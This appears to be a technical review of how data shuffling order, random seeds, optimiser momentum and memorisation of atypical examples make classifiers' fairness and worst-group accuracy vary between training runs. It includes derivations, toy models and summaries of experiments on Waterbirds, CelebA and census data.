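# How the order of training data and the memorisation of rare examples change a classifier's bias

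## Background: training in batches, minority groups and spurious features

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "landbird" or "waterbird", or a census record "earns more than $50,000" or "does not". Developers train it on examples labelled with the right answer. Here, a classifier is biased if it makes more errors, or a different kind of error, on some groups than on others. The usual explanations are problems with the data, such as too few examples of a group or labels that reflect past prejudice. But two classifiers trained on the same examples can have the same average score and still differ substantially in their errors on a small group. Two possible reasons are that the examples came in a different order and that a classifier can memorise rare examples instead of learning anything general from them.

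In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of a final layer and in the order of the examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs where the subject and object swap places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

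The random seed can also affect results for some groups of people more than others. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition system six times, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audio of the kind used in training, but by up to 4.68 points on Black speakers in a separate test collection, the group with the most errors. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the second collection is also a different kind of recording, and performance on unfamiliar recordings varied a lot in general. Neither this experiment nor the one by McCoy and colleagues isolates the effect of data order, because McCoy and colleagues also varied some starting weights, and the speech runs also differed in dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a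 network during training.

Researchers call the wider phenomenon predictive multiplicity, which *Same Model, Different People* (2026) defines as near-equally accurate models giving conflicting predictions for the same individual. Data order is one cause, and sampling is another. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), each run drew a different sample of the training data, and runs with similar overall error had widely varying error rates for subgroups. Such variation is harder to explain when every run uses the same examples.

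### How a classifier trains

A classifier's weights are the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. A loss function scores each prediction, with a high score for a bad one. Take two labels, written +1 and −1, and a model f that outputs a positive number for one and a negative number for the other. A common choice, which Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, use in their analysis, is the logistic loss:

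loss = log(1 + exp(−y · f(x)))

Here x is the input and y the right label. If y is +1, the loss is about 0.13 when the model outputs 2 and about 2.13 when it outputs −2. Standard training, formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all the training examples as small as possible. Every example counts equally in that average, so a group with 5% of the examples supplies only 5% of the terms.

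The gradient tells the training program how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. A gradient step moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset for every step takes a lot of computing power, so the program normally uses a batch, a small set of examples, instead. One full pass through the data is an epoch. For each epoch, the program usually shuffles the examples, divides them into batches and processes the batches in turn. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained for 300 epochs on about 137,000 census records in batches of 128, which makes 1,070 steps per epoch and about 321,000 in total. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so swapping two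 batches can change the result. Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and two consecutive checkpoints may classify members of a group quite differently.

In this report, batch learning means that the whole dataset is available from the start and the model passes through it repeatedly in small batches. In stream learning, examples arrive over time, the model sees each one once, and old data may never come back, so a model can be expected to lean towards recent data. Repeated passes may not remove the effects of order, even though every example returns in each epoch. Ginjala and colleagues used a single pass for most of their speech runs, and when they trained for three epochs with fresh shuffles, the spread in their main measure of group disparity grew by a factor of 1.20. This evidence is tentative because the longer runs also took more steps and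 the comparison used only four seeds.

The seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same "random" choices. A training program makes several such choices, and it is often unclear which ones "the seed" controls. Ganesh and colleagues set one seed just before building the network, to fix the initial weights, and another before the first shuffle, to fix the data order. Two of their runs with the same shuffling seed saw the same order in any given epoch, although the order changed from one epoch to the next. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so all three runs in each comparison went through the data in the same order. A reported "variation across seeds" therefore may or may not include the effect of data order.

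### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature determines the label and keeps doing so in new data. For a bird, that might be the shape of the bill or the feet. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data without determining it, as a lake behind a duck does. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form a group from each combination of a label and such an attribute. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 birds, and a classifier looks only at the background:

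| Group | Birds | Background-only answer | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 475 | landbird | 475 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | waterbird | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | landbird | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | waterbird | 475 |

This classifier has learned nothing about birds, but it gets 950 of them right, an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%. Deng and colleagues derive the general case for a simplified network. If the spurious feature agrees with the label with probability α, a network dominated by that feature has average accuracy α and worst-group accuracy zero.

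The two groups of 25 are minority groups, and in both the background points to the wrong label. Because these groups are so small, average accuracy can hide a difference between models. One classifier might get 940 of the 950 majority birds and 30 of the 50 minority birds right, while another gets all 950 majority birds but only 20 of the minority birds right. Both score 97.0% overall, but accuracy on the minority birds is 60% for the first and 40% for the second.

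### Measures of unfairness

When the groups are populations of people, researchers often compare rates of decisions instead of accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of people in the positive class whom the classifier puts there. If the positive class is people who would repay a loan, this is the share of them whom the classifier approves. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the positive class whom the classifier puts in it.

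Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive answers at the same rate in both populations. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could meet this condition by approving qualified applicants from one population and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. A perfect classifier would also fail it whenever the populations differ in the proportion of members who belong in the positive class. They propose two alternatives, equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

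Real classifiers seldom meet any of these conditions exactly, so experiments report the size of the gap. The average odds gap, the main fairness measure in the experiments of Ganesh and colleagues, is the mean of two absolute differences:

average odds gap = ½ (|difference in true positive rate| + |difference in false positive rate|)

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 for one population and 0.60 for another, and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.06. The differences are 0.20 and 0.04, and the gap, which is their average, is 0.12. If 40% of the first population and 60% of the second belong in the positive class, the classifier gives positive answers to 38.0% of the first and 38.4% of the second. It therefore looks almost perfectly fair by demographic parity, even though it wrongly gives negative answers to 20% of the people in the first population who belong in the positive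 class and 40% of those in the second.

Worst-group accuracy is calculated from the same four rates. Accuracy on the people who belong in the positive class is the true positive rate, and accuracy on everyone else is one minus the false positive rate. The four groups in the example thus have accuracies of 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.94, and the worst is 0.60. A developer could shrink the average odds gap by making the classifier worse for the better-served population, but this would leave worst-group accuracy unchanged or lower it. A smaller gap therefore does not always help the people whom the classifier served badly.

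### The datasets

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In its 4,795 training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough unusual cases to measure.

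CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for 40 attributes. One common task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute; blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Ganesh and colleagues use a different task, recognising whether the person is smiling, and compare men and women, so results on one task cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

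CivilComments holds online comments that people have rated as toxic or not, labelled for any mention of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The groups overlap because one comment may mention several identities. In *WILDS* (2020), a suite of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.1 points for the average and 3.6 for the worst group, which is the opening puzzle again on a widely used benchmark. Part of that difference arises because a few changed answers affect a small group's accuracy more than the average.

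ACSIncome is a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 from ten facts such as age, occupation and education. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) drew it from US census survey records, including 1,664,500 for 2018, to replace a dataset from 1994. In the 1994 data, $50,000 was such a high income that almost all women and Black people earned less, and a simple classifier looked more accurate on them than on everyone else. Ganesh and colleagues use the 195,665 records from California, where women who earn more than $50,000 are the smallest group.

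### Memorisation

Informally, a classifier memorises a training example when it fits that example in a way that depends on having seen it. For instance, it might correctly label a photograph of a duck in a forest by relying on an incidental detail of that photograph, which doesn't help it label other ducks in forests. Atypical examples, which are unlike most others with the same label, are natural candidates for memorisation, and members of minority groups are often atypical.

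A large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign that a network may be memorising training examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fitted every training image. In testing, it scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap for waterbirds on land, with 69.6% accuracy in training and 57.0% in testing. For landbirds on land, the same network scored 97.3% in training and 97.0% in testing. Such gaps do not prove that a network memorised any particular image, because proving that requires comparing models trained with and without the image.

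### Presentation order and learning order

The word "order" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them leads to bad inferences. Presentation order is the sequence in which the training program gives examples to the model, whether chosen by a person or generated at random. Learning order is the sequence in which the model learns features or examples, and it can be regular even when presentation order is random. For example, a bird classifier might come to rely on backgrounds in its first epoch and on bills and feet much later, however the examples are shuffled.

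In Deng and colleagues' mathematical analysis, every gradient step uses the entire training set, so there is no presentation order. The network still learns the spurious feature first when that feature is strong enough and the groups are unequal enough. Evidence that networks learn backgrounds before birds therefore does not show that shuffling matters. This tendency also cannot explain by itself why two runs on the same data end up with different errors, since both runs share it. Something else has to vary between them, and presentation order is one of the things that usually does.

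## Why the order of updates changes the trained model

A gradient step on one batch changes the weights, so the training program calculates the next batch's gradient at a different point. Because the loss surface curves, that gradient differs slightly from the one the same batch would have given before the step, so the order of the batches affects the trained model. If the loss were a linear function of the weights, each batch would give the same gradient at every point and the order would make no difference.

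### Two batches

Let two batches, A and B, have gradients g_A and g_B at the starting weights w. Let H_A and H_B be their matrices of second derivatives, known as Hessians, which give the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. With learning rate η, a step on A leads to w − ηg_A. At that point B's gradient is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A, because the weights have moved by −ηg_A. After the step on B, the weights are

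w_AB ≈ w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Swapping the letters gives the result of the opposite order:

w_BA ≈ w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are identical and cancel, which leaves

w_AB − w_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that for smooth losses and small η the error in this formula is at most a constant times η³. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the effect of a single swap to about a quarter. Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket. An online post, *the training example lie bracket*, describes calculating it for pairs of training examples in a real network. Order mattered more for features where the network's loss function had modelling problems. The post's hypothesis is that those problems were the cause.

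The same formula gives the effect of order on any chosen set of examples E. If g_E is the gradient of the loss on E, the loss on E after A then B minus the loss after B then A is about η² times the dot product of g_E with the bracket. If this is negative, the loss on E is lower when B comes last. E could be a minority group, but Sweeney tested whole datasets, predicting the better order for a language model and then training it in both orders. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases for data that teach a model to follow instructions and 98.9% for data on people's preferences. The predictions were much less accurate over longer runs. With 20 steps on each dataset, they were right in 73.1% and 72.2% of cases, where guessing would be right in 50%.

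### A whole epoch

For an epoch of N batches, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the corresponding sum, which they use to explain how an attacker could do damage by choosing the order:

w_end ≈ w − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

All gradients and Hessians here are those at the start of the epoch. The first sum is the same in every order, but the second contains H_j g_k only if batch k came before batch j. Swapping the two batches replaces that term with H_k g_j.

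An epoch of N batches has N(N − 1)/2 such pairs. The census runs of Ganesh and colleagues, with 1,070 steps per epoch, had 571,915. Many small contributions can add up, though they partly cancel under random shuffling. The error in the formula grows as N³η³, so the formula is accurate only when N times η is small, and a full epoch of ordinary training may well not meet that condition. The formula shows where the effect of order comes from, but it can't reliably predict the size of that effect over a long run.

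### A model with one weight

Take a model with a single weight w. Batches of type A have loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and batches of type B have loss ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Each epoch contains nine A batches and one B batch, so B plays the part of a minority group. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.8. With η = 0.1, the steps are

A: w becomes 0.9w + 0.1

B: w becomes 0.9w − 0.1

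Starting from w = 0, nine A steps raise the weight to 0.613, and a final B step lowers it to 0.451. If B comes first, it lowers the weight to −0.1, and the nine A steps then raise it to 0.574. In the two-batch formula, both Hessians equal 1 and g_A − g_B is always −2, so moving B one place later lowers the weight by 0.02 right after the two swapped steps. Nine such moves would lower the final weight by 0.18 if their effects added up, but later steps shrink the earlier differences, so the actual gap is 0.123.

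Repeating the same order for many epochs doesn't remove the gap. The weight at the end of each epoch settles at 0.693 if B always comes last and 0.881 if B always comes first, on either side of the optimum. The loss on B is 1.43 in the first case and 1.77 in the second, so the minority batch does better when it comes last. Smaller learning rates bring the two results together:

| Learning rate | Gap after one epoch | Settled weight, B last | Settled weight, B first | Settled gap |
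|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.693 | 0.881 | 0.188 |
| 0.01 | 0.00173 | 0.791 | 0.809 | 0.0181 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000179 | 0.7991 | 0.8009 | 0.0018 |

For small η, the gap after one epoch is about 18η², but the settled gap is about 1.8η, which shrinks much more slowly as η decreases. A smaller learning rate reduces each epoch's contribution, but the model also loses the contributions of earlier epochs more slowly. An effect of data order that is proportional to η² after one epoch can therefore become proportional to η when every epoch uses the same order.

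With a fresh shuffle before every epoch, B is equally likely to appear in any of the ten positions. At η = 0.1, the weight then averages exactly 0.8 over many runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.042. Shuffling removes the systematic error, but any one trained model may still lie on either side of the optimum. In this model, only the order of examples in the last few epochs has much effect on the final weight, because each epoch multiplies earlier differences by about 0.35, leaving only 0.5% of a difference after five more epochs.

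### When order cannot matter in the end

In full-batch descent, the simplest case, every step uses the whole dataset, so there is no order to vary. Deng and colleagues use this method in their analysis.

Order also stops mattering when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and has a single lowest point, if the learning rate falls towards zero slowly enough. The steps must be able to add up to an unlimited distance, because otherwise the weight may stop before it reaches the optimum. LeDoux (2026) remarks in *The Order Is The Message* that order is irrelevant to the final solution under convexity, but this is too broad, since the one-weight loss is convex and still gives two answers at a constant learning rate.

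The order of updates doesn't affect which perfect fit a linear model reaches when it is trained with squared loss from zero weights, even if it has more weights than examples and many settings fit the data perfectly. The gradient for an example with input x and target y is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of x, so every step adds a multiple of some training input and the weights always remain a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits every example. If there were two, their difference would be a combination of the inputs that is also at right angles to every input, and only zero is both. This solution also has the smallest norm, or length, because any other perfect fit adds a component at right angles to it.

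For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and both targets are 1. Training to convergence from zero weights ends at (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) whichever example comes first. The learning rate can stay constant if it is small enough for training to converge, because every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so no batch changes the weights any further. If the weights don't start at zero, training never changes the part of them at right angles to all the inputs, so the result depends on the initial weights but still not on the order.

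A related result holds for the logistic loss when a linear model can separate the two classes. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. This happens whatever the order of the examples, provided the learning rate is small enough and each epoch includes every example. However, the direction converges extremely slowly, so a training run of ordinary length can end while the order still affects the model.

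Ordinary network training breaks all of these conditions. It uses small batches and stops after a limited number of epochs. The network is not linear in its weights, and it starts from random or pretrained values. The loss is also not convex, which matters most if the learning rate falls towards zero.

A second one-weight model shows how a tiny early difference can become permanent. Let A have loss ¼(w² − 1)² − w and B have loss ¼(w² − 1)² + w, with one batch of each per epoch. The average loss has two equally low points, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a ridge between them at w = 0. Starting on the ridge with learning rate η = 0.1, one epoch of A then B leads to w = 0.0099, and B then A leads to −0.0099. After further epochs in the same order, the weight reaches about 0.94 in the first case and −0.94 in the second. Lowering the learning rate afterwards moves the two models further apart, to 1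 and −1. Starting exactly on a ridge is a special case.

### Optimisers that remember past gradients

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient steps. Most developers use an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, that also draws on earlier gradients. With momentum, it keeps a running average m and moves the weights along that:

new m = βm + (1 − β) × gradient

new w = w − η × new m

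If m starts at zero and β is 0.9, a common value, two steps in the order A then B give g_A a total weight of 1 − β² = 0.19 and g_B a weight of 1 − β = 0.10. Reversing the order swaps these weights, so the terms in η no longer cancel. The difference between the two orders is about −ηβ(1 − β)(g_A − g_B), which is proportional to η instead of η².

Momentum can reverse the direction of the effect. In the first one-weight model, a plain A step followed by a plain B step moves the weight from 0 to −0.01, which is nearer to B's optimum. With β = 0.9, the same two steps move it to 0.0089, which is nearer to A's, because B's gradient has only begun to act when training stops. This reversal concerns the last few steps, since most of the gradients from a long final run of B batches would have had time to act.

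Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, proves the general result and checks it on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The experiment compared blocks of data in the two orders at several values of the learning rate η. The order effect grew as η to the power 1.988 with plain steps and 0.998 with momentum, close to the predicted 2 and 1. AdamW, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, also gave a power near 1. These results hold for short stretches of training. Over many stretches, the effects of fresh shuffles partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of stretches. If the same order is repeated, the total can grow in direct proportion to that number.

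The order of updates can change the result of a close comparison. Sweeney trained a language model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using AdamW and 25 shuffles of each mixture. The sign of the difference in loss between the mixtures changed from one shuffle to another in 16.5% of comparisons at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at the highest. At the highest rate, the average difference was 0.00127, and the standard deviation from shuffling was 0.00422. By Sweeney's formula, detecting a difference this small reliably would take more than 170 shuffles of each mixture.

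In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) tested whether the optimiser's stored state carries the effects of earlier batches in image classifiers. For each of several types of network, they trained two copies from the same saved weights on the same images, but distorted the images differently for each copy, such as by blurring them or changing their colours. Both copies then trained on an identical second batch. The difference between the copies' predictions on 2,000 other images grew during that second stage, and grew more with higher momentum. When the researchers reset the optimiser before the second batch, the extra growth collapsed. The experiment is evidence about how training history persists, but it did not measure the effect of shuffling, because the two histories differed in how the images were distorted, not in their order.

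### Order as a form of training memory

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by the same researchers (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), treats order as one part of a wider phenomenon. They define training as having memory if the next update depends on the history of the run as well as on the current weights and batch. That history may survive in the optimiser's stored averages or in the state of the program that chooses examples. It may also survive in the path the weights have taken, because two orders can lead to different regions of the loss surface.

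These forms of memory last for different lengths of time. In a momentum average, a gradient's influence halves every 6.6 steps with β = 0.9 and every 693 steps with β = 0.999. The shuffle acts over an epoch. The path the weights take can have permanent effects, which resetting the optimiser can't undo.

The survey reports no new experiments, and its main criticism is that existing experiments often change several of these things at once. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose saving the complete state of a run, making two copies and changing only one thing in one of them for a limited number of steps. To study order, a researcher would change the sequence of batches in one copy and keep the weights, optimiser state and other random choices the same. Both copies would then continue training under the same settings, and the researcher would compare their predictions on a fixed set of examples, repeating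 the test with several seeds.

### The same examples in different sequences

The most dramatic result comes from the experiment in *The Order Is The Message*. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four runs used the same pairs, initial weights and AdamW settings, but different orders:

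| Order of the examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| One random order, same every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A fresh random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the right answer, same every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would score 0.01%. The model trained on fresh shuffles memorised the whole training set but learned almost nothing it could apply to new pairs, so here the order determined whether a network generalised or only memorised. The network also learned information from the order itself. When the sorting was based on 99, its strongest internal frequency was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although no single example contains information about the number 99.

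LeDoux ran the fresh shuffles and the sorting by answer with only one seed each, so the evidence about them is weaker than for the sorted order, which succeeded with five of six seeds, and the fixed random order, which succeeded with all six. A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in each batch, whereas fresh shuffling mixes them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the batches' sequence from the effect of their contents. The task is also unusual because almost any fixed order of these numbers contains repeating patterns that help with remainders, and photographs of birds have no obvious equivalent.

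The advantage was also much smaller when data were plentiful. With 97 in place of 9,973 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, every order except sorting by answer worked. At one setting of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the fixed random order took 230 epochs on average and fresh shuffles took 253. With a weaker penalty, they took 1,206 and 1,776. LeDoux did not study groups, so these results do not show whether order matters most for minority groups, where data are scarce.

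LeDoux also estimates that order accounts for 83% to 89% of the size of each epoch's total gradient, even with fresh shuffles. LeDoux compares an epoch's gradient with the average from three reshuffled epochs that start from the same weights, and counts the part that points in a different direction as the effect of order. Much of this effect may be noise that later epochs cancel. The share was also nearly the same in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so it doesn't measure how much order changes the final model.

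Other experiments look for traces of data order in trained models. Sweeney (2026), *Commutator Memory*, trained four language models with one plain step on each of two datasets, in both orders. Using the bracket, Sweeney could tell which model had come from which order in 92% of cases, where guessing would be right half the time. The trace faded with further training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found a longer-lasting trace after training a language model on several datasets in turn, for five epochs each. The model's internal activity reflected how recently it had trained on each subject, and this pattern persisted through additional training on mixed data.

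Evidence on the errors of ordinary classifiers is more limited. In *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), researchers trained an image classifier on handwritten digits twice and compared how the two versions told 2s from 7s. The versions relied on different parts of the digits, and the second mistook more 7s for 2s. The researchers attribute this to the order of the training data. But they compared only two runs, and if the initial weights also differed, that difference could explain the result just as well.

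## How much of the variation in fairness between training runs comes from shuffling

Ganesh and colleagues used separate seeds for the initial weights and the shuffling, and found that shuffling caused nearly all the variation in fairness between their runs. Other experiments suggest that every source of randomness contributes about equally, and that much of the variation is noise from small test sets.

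### Varying one source at a time

Ganesh and colleagues trained small networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, for 300 epochs on the Californian census records in ACSIncome. They trained 50 networks under each of three conditions: varying both the initial weights and the shuffling, varying only the initial weights, and varying only the shuffling. They compared the average odds gaps between men and women.

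When both the shuffling and the initial weights varied between runs, the fairness gap at epoch 300 differed widely, but the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, varied much less. The range of gaps was about as wide when only the shuffling varied, and much narrower when only the initial weights varied.

The researchers also followed the gap from epoch 100, by which time accuracy had levelled off, to epoch 300. For each pair of runs, they calculated the correlation between the two series of gaps. This is 1 if the gaps rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if they are unrelated. The averages over all pairs were:

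| Setting | Same shuffling, different initial weights | Same initial weights, different shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| ACSIncome, batches of 16 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, hidden layers of 2,048 and 64 units | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| ACSIncome, 30% dropout | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The ACSEmployment task is to predict from census data whether a person has a job. For CelebA, the small network recognised smiles from features that a larger, pretrained network had extracted from the photographs.

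If we treat each run's gap as the sum of a part shared by all runs with the same shuffling and a part specific to that run, a correlation of 0.94 means that the shared part accounts for 94% of the variance over epochs. The run-specific part accounts for the other 6%, so its standard deviation is about a quarter of the total standard deviation. But a correlation ignores differences in average level, so it would stay the same if one set of initial weights raised the gap by two points at every epoch. The narrow range at epoch 300 rules out a large effect of this kind.

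The dropout result is harder to interpret because the training program reseeded its random number generator with the epoch number at the start of every epoch, so different runs probably switched off the same units at the same steps. That may be why runs with different shuffling became slightly correlated. The experiment tested whether the pattern persists with dropout, but not how much variation dropout causes.

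Ganesh and colleagues attribute the variation in fairness to unstable predictions for small groups. In ACSIncome, the smallest group was women earning more than $50,000. The share of these women whose predicted class changed at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice as high as the share in any other group. Predictions for the smallest groups in the other two datasets also changed most.

However, small groups may also be harder to classify, and the experiment did not separate size from difficulty. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with the same number of training images in each of its 100 classes. Pairs of networks disagreed on 39.89% of test images in the ten classes where a single network did worst, and on 7.78% in the ten where it did best. Predictions for difficult classes can therefore be unstable even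 when those classes are no smaller than the others.

### One changed bit

By contrast, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that each source of randomness alone caused almost as much variation in accuracy as all of them together. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, 100 times per condition. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the shuffling varied, 0.23 when only the random cropping and flipping of training images varied, and 0.22 when only tiny rounding differences in the software varied. Varying everything at once gave 0.26, well below the roughly 0.47 expected if the four effects were independent and their variances added.

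Their explanation is that training is unstable, so any small difference between two runs grows until the runs are about as different as they can get. To test this, they changed one initial weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Over 100 runs, one-bit changes gave a standard deviation of 0.21 in final accuracy. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when everything varied. If this explanation is right, shuffling alone can produce the full variation, but fixing the order would barely reduce it.

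Fairness can vary even when the seed stays the same. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues tested five baseline systems and 22 techniques for reducing bias by repeating training with identical data, settings, hardware and seeds. Measures of fairness differed by up to 12.6 percentage points between runs. In a poster on the study, Qian (2022) gives an example in which a measure of bias was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in a rerun, on either side of a 20% threshold from a US legal case. As *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out, the same training procedure could therefore produce one model that complies with the law and another that doesn't.

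Shuffling is unlikely to explain differences between runs with the same seed, because a fixed seed normally fixes the shuffling too. How much rounding matters seems to depend on the system. Ko and colleagues found its effect negligible compared with the other sources of randomness.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that Summers and Dinneen used a deeper network. But they also tested simpler ones on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the share of test images on which two runs disagreed:

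| Network | Only initial weights varied | One bit changed | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 24.2% | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| 14 layers | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

A single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable, so depth does not explain why the census network behaved differently. Size does not seem to explain it either, because the correlations hardly changed when Ganesh and colleagues tried a larger network. That network has about 150,000 weights. The 64-unit network has only about 770 to fit 137,000 training records, if each of the ten census features enters as one number.

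The training regime is a better explanation. Ganesh and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 and mention no schedule for lowering it. When they extended one run to 3,000 epochs, the fairness gap was still fluctuating. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, gradually lowered the learning rate towards zero. The two one-weight models of the previous section show why this could matter. With a single valley and a constant learning rate, the weight's starting value stops mattering while recent batches keep moving it, so runs with the same order move together. With several valleys and a falling learning rate, recent batches matter less and runs differ mainly in which valley they have reached.

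Other findings fit this explanation. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let them vary, and the final accuracies differed nearly as much as when runs varied from the start. Variation that began later had a smaller effect. Ko and colleagues cite work by Fort and colleagues in which shuffling added more randomness than initial weights did at higher learning rates. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes the same work as finding that order mattered less than initial weights when the learning rate was below its best value. No experiment here has repeated the census runs with a falling learning rate, so the explanation remains untested on them.

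The effect of each source of randomness also depends on the length of training. Jordan repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and image augmentation. After one epoch, varying any one of them gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 from varying all three. Short experiments may therefore show separate contributions that disappear with longer training.

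The studies also measured different things. Ganesh and colleagues correlated a group statistic over many epochs, whereas Summers and Dinneen compared accuracy and individual predictions at the end of training. Two classifiers that each reject 30 of 100 qualified women have the same true positive rate for women, even if they reject different women. A shared order might therefore make group rates move together without making individual predictions the same.

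Ko and colleagues trained deep image networks and recorded accuracy after every epoch. Like the census networks, those with the same batch order followed very similar accuracy paths even when their initial weights differed. Combining their predictions still improved accuracy on the most difficult classes, so the predictions must have differed. These results suggest that shuffling dominates in larger networks too, most clearly in statistics tracked from epoch to epoch.

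The difference affects how to read published error bars. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* used the same shuffling in every run and treats the spread across seeds as a lower bound on the full spread. The full spread is close to that bound if Summers and Dinneen's results apply, but could be about four times as large if the census results do.

Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the spread in fairness across runs from the spread across epochs of a single run. On ACSIncome, the two distributions of fairness gaps were very similar, and their cumulative shares never differed by more than 0.07. This shortcut would save a lot of computing, but it probably depends on a learning rate that stays high enough for the model to keep changing. If the rate falls to almost zero, the last epochs will have similar fairness gaps even when separate runs differ.

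### Real differences and test noise

A classifier's accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of its accuracy on new examples. With enough runs, some will look unusually good by chance. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 seeds and obtained accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that spread would typically have a range of about 1.8 points, almost exactly what Picard found, though Picard took the range as evidence that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

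Jordan found that a random seed that did well on one set of test images had almost no advantage on another. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each and divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

This is what would happen if different images flipped between right and wrong independently from run to run. If a proportion ε_i of runs gets test example i wrong, and errors on different examples are independent, the variance of accuracy on n examples is

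variance = (1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i)

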